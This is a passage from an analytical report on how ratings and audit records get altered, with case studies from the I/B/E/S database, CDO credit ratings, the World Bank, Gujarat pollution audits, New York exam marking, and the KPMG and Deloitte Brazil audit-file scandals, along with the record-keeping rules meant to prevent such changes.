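Evaluators also cannot report a change they never discover. Martin Phillips took three months to find out that somebody had replaced one of his EPA assessments, so he could not have reported it in a survey in the second month. The surveys are therefore good evidence that pressure is common among evaluators who respond to them, but weak evidence of how many ratings have been altered.

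### What an archive has to keep

Comparing archived ratings avoids the problems of memory and self-selection because it doesn't rely on people volunteering information. It works only if a record survives to compare with the published rating, and the differences found by any kind of comparison may have an innocent explanation.

| What researchers compare | What must survive | An innocent reason for a gap |
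|---|---|---|
| Older and newer copies of the same ratings | A dated copy that the record-keeper cannot edit | Clerical errors, or a new rating scale applied to old entries |
| The rating and the result of the evaluator's own formula | The formula's result for each case | The evaluator knew something that the formula leaves out |
| Two evaluators' ratings of the same project | Both ratings, side by side | The second evaluator had newer or better evidence |

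When only one version of the ratings survives, researchers can sometimes look for scores clustered just above a pass mark, as they did with re-scored school exams in New York (covered in the next section).

### Seven copies of one database

Analysts at brokerage firms publish advice on whether to buy or sell a company's shares. The data company Thomson Financial collected this advice in a database called I/B/E/S and converted it to a scale from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell). Researchers use the database to test whether analysts give good advice or favour their employers' clients, and investors use it to test trading strategies.

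In *Rewriting History*, Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009) compared seven full copies of the database, obtained between 2000 and 2007. They matched each recommendation in one copy with the same recommendation in the next by brokerage firm, company and date, leaving out any newer than the older copy. A recommendation from 1995 should look the same in 2003 and 2004, so there should have been almost no differences.

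There were a great many changes. The table gives those between the 2003 and 2004 copies, and the totals for all six pairs of consecutive copies.

| Type of change | 2003 to 2004 | All six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Different recommendation, such as "hold" instead of "buy" | 2,411 | 15,828 |
| Recommendation deleted | 3,965 | 131,413 |
| Recommendation added | 33,335 | 74,214 |
| Analyst's name removed | 18,059 | 23,838 |

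The 57,770 changes in the middle column amount to 17.4% of the 332,145 recommendations in the 2003 copy. The share ranged from 1.6% between the last two copies to 21.7% between the 2004 and 2005 copies. The 21.7% was mostly due to 92,244 deletions.

Ljungqvist and colleagues found that the changes were not random. In every copy, bold recommendations, those far from other analysts' views, were more likely to change. The recommendations that disappeared between the 2002 and 2003 copies had been unusually optimistic, averaging 1.63, while those that appeared were more cautious, averaging 2.45. Nearly all the removals of names happened between the 2002 and 2004 copies. A suspicious reader could easily suppose that brokers had arranged to have their most embarrassing recommendations deleted and their analysts' names removed.

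The rest of the evidence does not fit that story well. The twelve mostly large brokerage firms punished in a legal settlement over conflicts of interest in their research would have had the most to hide. Their recommendations were over-represented among the changes to the 2000 and 2001 copies but under-represented among the changes to the later copies, when the names disappeared. The changes also made past advice look less optimistic in four of the six pairs and more optimistic in the other two. A clerical error that affects one firm's whole file can also produce a pattern, because a firm's analysts share habits.

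Thomson said that data-handling errors going back to before 2000 had added, dropped and altered tens of thousands of records. Ljungqvist and colleagues saw little obvious reason for a data company to falsify its own history, and they treated the changes as errors. Such a comparison can easily mislead. They had to withdraw their first draft after Thomson gave them new information, according to WatersTechnology's *Academics to Revise Report on 'Missing' Thomson Data*.

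Some of the changes were deliberate. Thomson had recoded some old recommendations at the brokers' request after the brokers changed their rating scales. A firm that moves from five grades to three has a fair reason to want its history on one scale. But the recoded entry no longer shows what investors read at the time, and the evaluator's employer had asked for the change. Thomson's corrected 2007 copy still contained these changes, so the researchers reversed them before using it as their standard. Storing the recoded grade next to the original would have put the history on one scale and preserved what investors read.

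The errors affected results drawn from the data. In the 2007 copy, shares rose by an average of 3.02% over the three days around an upgrade, compared with 2.30% in the 2004 copy. Most copies also made analysts' skill at picking shares look more lasting than it was. After an earlier version of the paper, Thomson began confidentially warning selected clients in May 2007. It later planned a database that would show each recommendation in its original form.

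Nobody could have found these changes in the current database, which always looked complete. If Thomson had given an outsider a hash of the database each year, its customers would have known that the history had changed, but they would still have needed an old copy to find out which entries were different.

### Ratings compared with the agency's own model

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they also rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds whose income a bank divides into layers called tranches. Investors in the top tranche are paid first, so they lose money only if a large part of the pool defaults. This tranche usually gets the best rating, AAA. The larger the AAA tranche, the more the bank can sell at a high price.

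Credit rating agencies used computer models to estimate how much of a pool could safely be rated AAA. For *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) obtained one large agency's data, including the model's results, on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They could calculate the agency's adjustment to each CDO by subtracting the AAA share the model allowed from the share the agency approved. For example, if the model allowed 60% of a pool to be AAA and the agency approved 72%, the adjustment was 12 percentage points.

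In their 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang found that adjustments were upward in 84% of CDOs and averaged 12.1 points. Adjustments were largest where the model's results were lowest. In the lowest fifth of CDOs, the model allowed 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. In the highest fifth, the model allowed 85.3% and the agency added almost nothing. The gap between these two groups was 43 points in the model's results and 16 points in the figures investors saw.

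An adjustment is not in itself an alteration, because the evaluator was the agency's rating committee, which was supposed to use its judgment. The committee could consider factors the model left out, such as an unusually good manager or an insurance policy that would cover losses. Griffin and Tang tested this explanation with data on managers' experience, insurance and other investor protections, and none of these factors accounted for the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades by July 2009, so the committee's extra information, if it had any, did not make the ratings more accurate.

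The CDOs with large adjustments may have been riskier from the start, but that does little to defend the agency, because it means that the model had captured the risk and the committee had overruled it. A fairer defense is that hardly anyone foresaw the collapse in house prices. The committee may have been honestly overconfident, and the figures can't separate that from a wish to please the banks that paid for the ratings. The emails did not settle the question either. Griffin and Tang noted that US regulators had examined more than two million of them and that the evidence of wrongdoing was mainly limited to a few embarrassing messages.

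Another discrepancy is harder to attribute to judgment. The agency published the maximum default risk for an AAA rating, but only 1.4% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met that standard. More than nine in ten met only the looser standard for AA, the grade below. Around 1 April 2007 the agency began applying its published standard to new CDOs, but it kept using the looser one in follow-up reports on older CDOs. The looser standard added only 2.7 points to the average AAA share, but Griffin and Tang thought it could matter more than this suggests because many tranches were close to the edge of a grade.

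Taking both discrepancies together, they estimated that the AAA tranches should on average have been rated BBB, several grades lower, and that the difference in value across the 916 CDOs was about $86 billion.

The banks could pressure rating agencies without asking for anything improper. A bank that disliked an agency's view could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to a competitor. It also had free access to the agency's software, so it often knew what rating the model would give before it asked for one. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies adjusted ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This would be expected if agencies were trying to keep customers, though an agency might also have learned from its competitor's assumptions. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one, which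 counts against the idea that agreement between two agencies made a rating safer.

Outsiders could not have made this comparison from published ratings, because it requires the model's result for each CDO. This is why it is useful to require agencies to record departures from their models, as a later section discusses.

### Two ratings of the same World Bank project

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group mainly evaluates the Bank's own projects. When a project ends, the manager who supervised its last stage rates it and writes a completion report or has one written. The group then selects some projects for a second evaluation, usually with a visit to the country, and rates them itself. The Bank keeps both ratings in a database that it opened to the public in 2011.

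The group is far more separate from the Bank's management than the Doing Business team was. *What influences World Bank project evaluations?* (Kilby and Michaelowa, 2016) describes how this came about. The Bank's president set up the unit in 1970, and at first its head answered to a vice-president appointed by the president. In 1975, under pressure from the US Congress, the Bank put the unit under a director-general who reports to the board of executive directors, the representatives of the member countries. Only the board can appoint or remove the director-general, who can never return to a job in the part of the Bank that runs projects, so managers there cannot offer a good post in return for good ratings. Project staff and borrowing governments can comment on a draft but cannot edit it, and the group attaches the borrower's comments to the final report.

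In 16% of the 1,590 projects in Kilby and Michaelowa's data that had both ratings, one rating was satisfactory and the other unsatisfactory. The Bank's figure measures how often two evaluators disagreed, so it is not directly comparable with the 1% of assessments in which the CQC changed its own overall rating after showing providers its drafts.

Disagreement can have ordinary causes. The group typically finishes its evaluation one to five years after a project closes, and a water system that worked on the day of the completion report may have broken down by then. The sample is also not random, because the group was more likely to choose projects with poor-quality completion reports, projects that managers had rated satisfactory, and projects in countries that attract many tourists. The group once aimed to evaluate every project, but by 1997 it had cut this target to a quarter, partly because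 of other work. A second evaluation took about six weeks of staff time in 2011, so this method takes much more work than storing an old copy.

The database contains both ratings for nearly every project evaluated since about 1995. For projects evaluated in the early years, it contains only the group's rating, so nobody can use it to see how far managers had overrated them.

Kilby and Michaelowa also checked whether the group favoured politically important countries. The group reports to governments' representatives, and earlier research had linked the Bank's lending to geopolitics. The only political factor associated with the group's ratings was whether the country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Kilby and Michaelowa examined seven political variables when studying which projects the group selected, and if they tested the same seven on the ratings at the usual 5% threshold,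 there was about a 30% chance of at least one false positive. Their result is therefore mildly reassuring about the group's independence.

Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2025) are more suspicious in *Strategic Evaluations*. In 2016 China opened the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) with 57 founding members, 27 of which borrowed from the World Bank. In the first three years, the founders cut their new World Bank infrastructure projects by more than 20%. Qian and colleagues argue that the World Bank needed to win them back without encouraging other countries to leave. Larger loans or looser conditions would have been noticed, but hardly anyone reads project evaluations, so the World Bank could favour these countries with generous ratings without attracting much attention.

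The researchers compared ratings before and after 2016 and found that the founders' ratings had risen relative to those of other countries. The Independent Evaluation Group was also less likely to downgrade the founders' projects. The researchers thought that three interviews with World Bank economists made the explanation plausible.

The finding about downgrades is the hardest to interpret. If managers had inflated the founders' ratings and the group had stayed strict, the group should have downgraded those projects more often, but it did so less often. Either the projects were better, or the group was lenient too. The founders' projects might have been better without any favouritism, because founders could now take some proposals to another bank, which would change the mix that remained. The data cannot rule out either explanation. Comparing two ratings can reveal a bias that only one evaluator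 has, but if both evaluators share the bias, their ratings will agree and appear accurate.

### The tone of a thousand reports

Most evaluations have no score to compare, only text. In *Institutional design and biases in evaluation reports by international organizations*, Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner (2023) trained software to classify almost a million sentences from 1,082 evaluation reports and calculated the share of positive judgments in each report. Nine organisations in the United Nations system had published the reports between 2012 and 2020.

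Eckhard and colleagues wanted to know whether the tone of a report depended on who controlled the evaluation. In some of these organisations the member states approve the evaluation unit's budget, head and list of topics, and in others senior management does. This made no systematic difference, but reports that the operating units had commissioned on their own work were more positive than those from a central evaluation unit, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as the kind of activity.

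This suggests that evaluators' distance from the people whose work they review matters more than who approves the budget. The British reports provide weak support for this. Of those written inside government, 62% supported the policy, compared with 52% of those by university academics, a gap too small to be statistically reliable. Operating units might also choose to evaluate projects they already know went well, and software that reads only final reports can't distinguish this from someone cutting a harsh paragraph from the draft.

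## Experiments and reforms that tested the controls

To test whether a control protects ratings, researchers have to introduce it for some evaluators and not others, or at a known date, and compare the results. They have done this with pollution auditors in India, exam markers in New York and company auditors in several countries. The studies cover independent pay, moving marking away from people with a stake in it, and naming evaluators. None tested an audit trail on its own.

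### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The rules gave auditors good reason to be honest. The regulator could strike them off for a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But a factory could buy an audit for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while visiting a typical textile plant and testing the samples cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably did not take the samples. The regulator distrusted the reports and hardly used them.

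For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit arrangement at 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. Each of the 233 had to accept an auditor assigned by lottery, whom the researchers paid 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Technicians from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks.

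In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent technicians to factories under the old rules without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. The percentages for all pollutants below come from the researchers' estimates, and dust means fine particles in chimney smoke.

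| Readings | Old rules: auditors | Old rules: back-checks | New rules: auditors | New rules: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Dust, just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Most dust readings fell just under it, which suggests that auditors chose false figures that would let a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%, and the clustering just under the limit shrank but did not disappear.

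The evidence suggests that the new scheme's results did not come mainly from better auditors volunteering for it. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the central fund was paying. This estimate uses only the auditors' own readings. When the researchers also compared those readings with the back-checks, the difference within firms was similar in size to the overall one but no longer statistically significant.

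### Why the trial can't show which change worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because they had too few factories to test each one separately, and because they doubted that some would work alone. Auditors paid a fixed fee from a central fund could still win work by being lenient if factories chose them, and auditors assigned by lottery could still be bribed if nobody checked their readings. Of the four changes, random assignment and central payment removed the future contracts that a lenient auditor could expect, back-checks raised the chance of exposure, and the bonus meant that auditors lost money for each false reading.

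The fee was also almost double the 24,000 rupees that factories under the old rules reported paying. Auditors who skip samples because the fee doesn't cover them may start taking them if the fee is higher, whoever pays it. But the researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000 rupees, more than the extra 21,000 in pay, so higher pay alone was unlikely to make auditors honest.

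The bonus is the only part whose effect has separate evidence. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings vary) when the bonus began. The researchers read this as a sign that the bonus made auditors more accurate. But at the same time, they held a new lottery to allocate the auditors and showed each firm how accurate its first-year readings had been. Either change could have contributed to the jump.

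The large fall in false reports in the table is from the end of the second year, when all the changes were in force. Auditors were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before the bonus, so the other changes had some effect without it. The trial cannot show how much of that effect came from separating auditors from the factories' money and how much came from the back-checks.

### Cleaner factories

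About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the gap to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine.

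The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the improvement. They were the most likely to be punished after an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where it was more than 10 times the limit. If the regulator had never acted on bad reports, accurate readings would probably have had little effect.

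Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost of the new rules at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They also warned that the results might fade after two years, for example if the technicians doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Exam marking in New York

Pupils in New York State take the Regents exams to graduate from high school. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the main pass mark is 65, with a lower mark of 55 for a basic diploma that the state has since phased out for most pupils. Until 2012, teachers marked their own school's papers. The state told schools to re-mark maths and science papers that scored 60 to 64, and head teachers could order the same for scores of 50 to 54.

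Moderation covered only narrow fails, so second markers could correct harsh marks but not generous ones. Even honest re-marking would therefore push scores up.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1.6 million exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. The city's data contained only final scores, not the original marks or the markers' names, so the researchers had to infer changes from the pattern of scores.

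In a large group of pupils, the number who get each score should rise and fall smoothly. The researchers drew a smooth curve through the scores well away from the pass marks and used it to predict how many pupils should have scored just below and just above them. They then averaged the number of papers missing below the pass mark and the number of extra papers at or just above it:

changed papers = ½ × (papers missing below + extra papers above)

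Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 papers at every score from 60 to 65, but there are only 500 at each score from 60 to 64 and 3,300 at 65. Then 2,500 papers are missing below 65 and 2,300 are extra at 65. The estimated number of changed papers is the average of the two, 2,400, or 40% of the 6,000 expected in that range. For English the range extends a few points higher, because one more mark on an essay usually raises the final score by four points, so a 63 becomes a 67.

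The real figures were close to those in this invented example. Teachers had raised about 44% of the scores within reach of a pass mark, or about 6% of all papers. The practice was common across schools, with a share of about 24% at a school in the lowest tenth for such changes and about 56% at one in the highest tenth.

Honest correction of errors does not explain the pattern. Corrected scores would have fallen across a range, but in maths and science almost all the extra papers were exactly at the pass mark. The bulge also appeared in English and history, where the state had no re-marking rule. Scores in state tests for younger children, which the state marked centrally, showed no bulge at the pass marks.

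### Why teachers raised the scores

The changes did not seem to come from pressure on schools. They were at least as common before the city began grading schools partly on pass rates. In a city experiment that paid staff bonuses if their school met targets that included pass rates, teachers raised 41% of the scores within reach of a pass mark, against 44% in schools without the bonus. They also raised scores in optional subjects that pupils did not need to graduate. The habit seemed specific to particular groups of teachers. The rate of changes in one period predicted the rate in the next where the same teachers stayed in a subject, but hardly at all where all of them had left.

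Dee and colleagues concluded that teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. The condition for when altering a rating is worthwhile assumes a selfish gain. These teachers gained little personally, so threatening a penalty seems less effective than removing the opportunity to alter ratings.

### The ban on re-marking and the move to central marking

In February 2011 the Wall Street Journal published an exposé of the bulge. According to *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016), it was based on the researchers' analysis. The state's education department admitted that it had known of the anomalies for some time. In May the state banned the re-marking of narrow fails and told schools to mark each written answer only once.

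The city then tried central marking, in which teachers from other schools marked the papers. In June 2012, 164 high schools took part, and the rest followed in 2013. The table shows the share of scores near the 65 pass mark that were raised by teachers.

| June exams | Rule in force | Schools that moved to central marking in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school marks, re-marking required or allowed | 73% | 62% |
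| 2011 | Own school marks, re-marking banned | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Central marking for the first group only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | Central marking for all | None detected | None detected |

The ban removed about four-fifths of the changes. This suggests that most teachers would misuse a rule requiring them to review scores but would not break a rule against reviewing them. The newspaper coverage may also have contributed, because it appeared four months before the June 2011 exams and teachers knew that people were looking at the scores.

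The evidence for central marking is stronger, because in 2012 both groups of schools gave exams in the same month under the same ban. Changes stopped in the schools with central marking and continued in the others. The researchers found no sign that the city had picked schools with better pupils or stricter teachers. They could not tell whether central marking would have worked without the ban, because no school tried that.

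### What happened to the pupils

Dee and colleagues also used the end of the practice to estimate how the changes had affected pupils, comparing pupils near the pass mark with pupils safely above it, before and after 2011. Raising a pupil's score increased the chance of graduating within four years by about 17 percentage points. It reduced the chance of completing the courses for the most advanced diploma by about 10 points, though this estimate is much less certain.

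After the reform, about half of the pupils whose scores would previously have been raised re-took the exam, passed and graduated with an ordinary diploma. About 23% never passed but would not have graduated even with a raised score. About 17% did not get a diploma but would have with a raised score. The other 10% studied more, passed and went on to harder courses. Across the city, raised scores had produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year.

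The practice helped some pupils and harmed others. Among pupils near a pass mark, teachers raised scores somewhat less often for Black and Hispanic pupils and for those with poor behaviour records. Recording each override would have let teachers be lenient while showing which pupils benefited.

### Naming the auditor in Britain

The senior accountant who leads an audit of a company's accounts and takes responsibility for the opinion is called the engagement partner. Firms in many countries used to sign the audit report only in the firm's name. British law has required the partner to sign personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

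Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British audits before and after the change. Audit quality can't be observed directly, so they looked for indirect signs of it. Abnormal accruals fell after the change. These are accounting entries, such as income recorded but not yet received, that are larger or smaller than a statistical model predicts, and they can be a sign that managers are manipulating profits. Fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, which is the same kind of clue as the bulge at the New York pass mark. Auditors also issued more qualified reports, which state a reservation about the accounts.

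Carcello and Li reported that audits also became more expensive, and that comparisons with similar American and European companies generally supported the result. Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* quotes one of their explanations, that a partner who feels more accountable has the team do more work.

The effect of signing is hard to isolate because the first signed reports came just after the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. A foreign comparison group solves this problem only if the crisis affected auditors in each country in the same way.

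The effect of a signature rule can depend on the country. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues studied the rule in the Netherlands by comparing it with Britain, which did not introduce its rule at the same time. They found no substantial change in audit quality.

### Naming the auditor in the United States

In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, suggested that partners sign audit reports. It argued that signing would make them feel more responsible. The accounting firms objected that partners already had reputations to protect and that signing would expose them to lawsuits. The PCAOB's *Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2015) instead requires firms to name the partner on a separate form, with no signature from the partner, for reports issued from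 31 January 2017. The form appears on the regulator's website up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an official filing.

Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) studied the rule's first few months in *What's in a Name?* They compared each company with itself a year earlier and found that several measures of audit quality had improved and that fees had risen. But audits might have been improving for other reasons, so they looked for companies that the rule had not affected.

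One comparison group consisted of large companies that had already named their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and published the recording or transcript. Another consisted of companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule took effect. If audits improve by 5% both for newly named partners and for partners whose names were already public, naming the partners did not cause the improvement.

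Eight of the nine measures showed no reliable difference once the researchers made these comparisons. On the ninth, companies with newly named partners recognised bad news in their profits sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to those that had reported just before the rule.

Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the same rule, finding better audits, higher fees and faster reports in its first year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this result came from comparing each company with its own previous year. Both teams agree that audits improved in 2017 but disagree about whether naming the partner was the reason.

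The American study may have missed an effect of naming. Its margins of error allow for one of up to a third of a standard deviation, which is larger than the fall in pollution in Gujarat. The comparison groups were also imperfect, because a partner introduced at a shareholders' meeting is less publicly identified than one listed in a searchable database, and companies that report in autumn tend to be in different industries from those that report in spring.

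### Why the British and American results differ

Chan Li co-wrote both papers, yet their findings differ, partly because of the comparison groups. The American study could use companies in the same country under the same regulator, whereas the British study had to use foreign ones.

The rules also differed. A British partner signs the document that investors read, while an American partner's name appears on a separate form that few investors may open. Some early American studies found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024).

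American partners also had more at stake before their names were published. Their regulator could already fine or ban them personally, and investors could sue. American audits are so risky because many investors can sue together in class actions, which Britain does not allow. Naming partners adds to the consequences of being exposed, and where those are already severe, a little more may not change anyone's behaviour.

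Later studies have mostly looked at other effects of naming audit partners. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information Environment*, found that analysts had better information about British companies after the signature rule, partly because audits had improved. The American forms also let outsiders study individual partners. Researchers who linked partners to the accounts of 2,829 companies found differences associated with something as trivial as how common the partner's first name was (George Mason University, 2025). This suggests it matters who leads an audit, which was one argument for naming partners, but not that naming partners makes them better.

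Naming audit partners could also do harm. In Deng, Kim and Ye's model (*Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*), a firm may assign a good partner to the wrong clients so that the partner's record attracts less notice from other employers, which makes audits worse.

### How close these cases come to a manager changing a rating

In Gujarat, the auditors wrote down false readings from the start, so nobody had to change them later, and an audit trail would have preserved the false figures. The trial is most relevant to cases where a sponsor controls an evaluator's next contract, as the World Bank's managers did with the Doing Business staff on short contracts.

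Two features of the trial would be hard to copy inside an organisation that rates itself. The people who ran the central fund wanted accurate readings, whereas a fund run by the director's own office would leave him in control of the evaluators' pay. A technician could also measure the same chimney again ten days later. No second team can inspect All Saints Academy as it was in November 2022, so a different grade from a later inspection proves much less than a second chimney reading.

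The New York exams are the closest match to changing a rating after the fact. Teachers raised scores after the papers had been marked, and the city's file kept only the new score. But these teachers were usually the marker's colleagues, not superiors, and they acted more out of kindness than fear. The data do not show how often a head teacher pressured anyone.

Central marking should also work against a bullying manager, as long as the manager has no authority over the new markers and cannot edit the scores afterwards. At the EPA, by contrast, colleagues and managers in the same office could upload a new version of Martin Phillips's assessment. The researchers' method of finding changes is harder to use elsewhere because it needs thousands of scores near a pass mark. A director who changes one important rating a year would not create a noticeable bulge in the scores.

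The audit studies address the problem least directly, because the rules they examine name the engagement partner, the most senior person on the team, who could overrule a junior auditor. The junior who found the fault stays anonymous. The studies therefore test whether publicity makes the partner more careful, not whether it helps a subordinate refuse to change a finding. Testing that would require naming the people who reached the original finding and comparing what they first wrote with what the firm published. The researchers had only the published accounts and reports, since the first drafts stayed inside the firms.

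## Record-keeping rules in auditing, credit rating and clinical trials

American audit firms must keep the evidence behind every audit report. An auditor's opinion on a company's accounts is a rating, and the working papers are the evidence for it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the firms, inspects a selection of audits and judges them largely from these papers. An audit firm therefore keeps the evidence used to judge its own work, and it has a lot to lose from a bad inspection.

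### When an audit file closes

The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the American standard on audit documentation, requires auditors to finish their work, and supervisors to finish reviewing it, before the report comes out. The firm then has 14 days to assemble the final file. After that, nobody may delete or discard anything, and the firm must keep the file for seven years after the report. People may still add documents, but each addition must show its date, who prepared it and why it was added.

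Auditors must also keep information that contradicts their final view, along with records of how they settled differences of opinion. A team member who still disagrees at the end should write that down. The EPA's toxics office had no such way to record dissent. Even with this rule, some junior auditors will prefer to keep quiet, because the partner who decides on their next job will probably read the dissent.

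An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to tell from the file what the team did, who did it, who reviewed it and when. If the file doesn't show that the team did some work, someone's recollection is not enough to prove it. Auditors therefore have a good reason to document their work as they do it, but a firm that is about to be inspected also has a strong reason to add missing records and backdate them.

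Altering or destroying audit records can be a crime. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded papers about its client Enron. Section 802 of the act provides for up to 20 years in prison for anyone who knowingly alters, destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not started. It also requires accountants to keep audit papers for five years. Prosecutors have to prove intent, whereas the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) can punish a deletion made after the deadline for completing the audit file, whatever the motive.

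### KPMG and the 45-day window

Until recently, audit firms had 45 days to close a file. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), shows what can happen in that time. KPMG admitted the facts in the order. The SEC regulates American securities markets and oversees the PCAOB.

The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on those inspections, and he brought with him the confidential list of audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect in 2015. In March 2016, a PCAOB employee who had just missed a promotion phoned a former colleague who had moved to KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients on the new list. The same employee leaked another list in 2017.

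| List reached KPMG | State of the audit files | What happened to the papers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | All but two locked | No sign of changes |
| March 2016 | Reports issued, files still open | Staff reviewed and revised them |
| February 2017 | Audits still under way | A partner's suspicions ended the scheme before anyone could change them |

In 2016 David Middendorf, who oversaw audit quality across the firm, agreed with two other partners to have the papers for seven banks on the list reviewed again. Head-office staff suggested edits, and the audit teams decided which to adopt. One of the partners hid the purpose by telling the teams on 35 bank audits that the review was ordinary wrap-up work.

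The PCAOB's 2016 inspectors then had no criticism of how KPMG checked banks' general allowances for bad loans, which had been a problem for years. They considered two of the audits so good that they wanted to know what KPMG had done right. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the same area in six. The comparison is rough because the banks were different, but the difference is large.

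KPMG's leaders had a leaked list in both 2015 and 2016, but they changed papers only in the year when the files were open. This is weak evidence because it covers only two years at one firm, and the SEC's sharp criticism of KPMG's audits in February 2016 gave the partners a stronger motive that year. It is still the best evidence here that a closing date stops people who would otherwise change a file.

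The PCAOB (2024) later cut the limit from 45 days to 14. The new limit applied first to firms that audit more than 100 companies, and a year later to the rest. By the time of the phone call, a 14-day limit would have required KPMG to close the file on any audit it had reported on before 14 March 2016, two weeks earlier. In *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*, the trade journalist Jason Bramwell lists less opportunity for improper changes among the expected benefits. KPMG now locks its electronic papers within two business days, which suggests that 14 days is still generous.

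The standard does not require anyone to date or explain a change made inside the window. This may be why the SEC punished KPMG for failing to act with integrity and for poor quality control, rather than for breaking the documentation standard. An append-only log running from the first day of each audit would have shown a burst of edits to seven banks' papers just after 28 March.

The SEC's order also describes a simpler kind of tampering, in which KPMG auditors lowered the pass mark on online tests they had to pass after training courses. The web link to each test contained the pass mark, for example "MasteryScore=70". Until November 2015, some auditors edited this number without changing their answers, and some passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right. Twenty-eight people edited links in this way at least four times.

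KPMG paid $50 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Cynthia Holder, the former colleague who took the phone call, pleaded guilty to fraud charges over the leaked information and served eight months in prison. An appeals court then ruled in another case that confidential regulatory information is not "property" under the wire fraud law. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that a judge vacated her convictions and those of three others who had pleaded guilty, and that the government dropped its cases against Middendorf and the man who leaked the list, both of whom had been convicted at trial. The threat of prison for such a scheme now looks weaker than it did in 2018.

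### Deloitte Brazil's second set of papers

Deloitte's Brazilian firm changed papers long after the deadline. On 8 March 2012 the PCAOB told it that inspectors would look at its audit of the airline Gol for 2010, and they began their main work 18 days later. The PCAOB's *In the Matter of Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu Auditores Independentes* (2016) describes how, in between, the partner in charge, José Domingos do Prado, had colleagues rewrite the file and then made more changes himself. Together they altered 56 papers from the audit and 14 from the quarterly reviews.

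The originals showed that do Prado had accepted Gol's plan to gradually write off some deposits that it could not support. The new versions hid this. They also cited an accounting rule that would have excused an error in Gol's revenue, although the team thought of that rule only months after the audit. Other changes reversed findings that some of Gol's computer controls did not work.

For another audit in the same inspection, CDs containing some of the papers had gone missing. A partner altered drafts of those papers, had them put on new CDs, and told a manager to set his computer's clock back so the CDs would look old enough. The firm assured the inspectors that nobody had changed either file since it closed.

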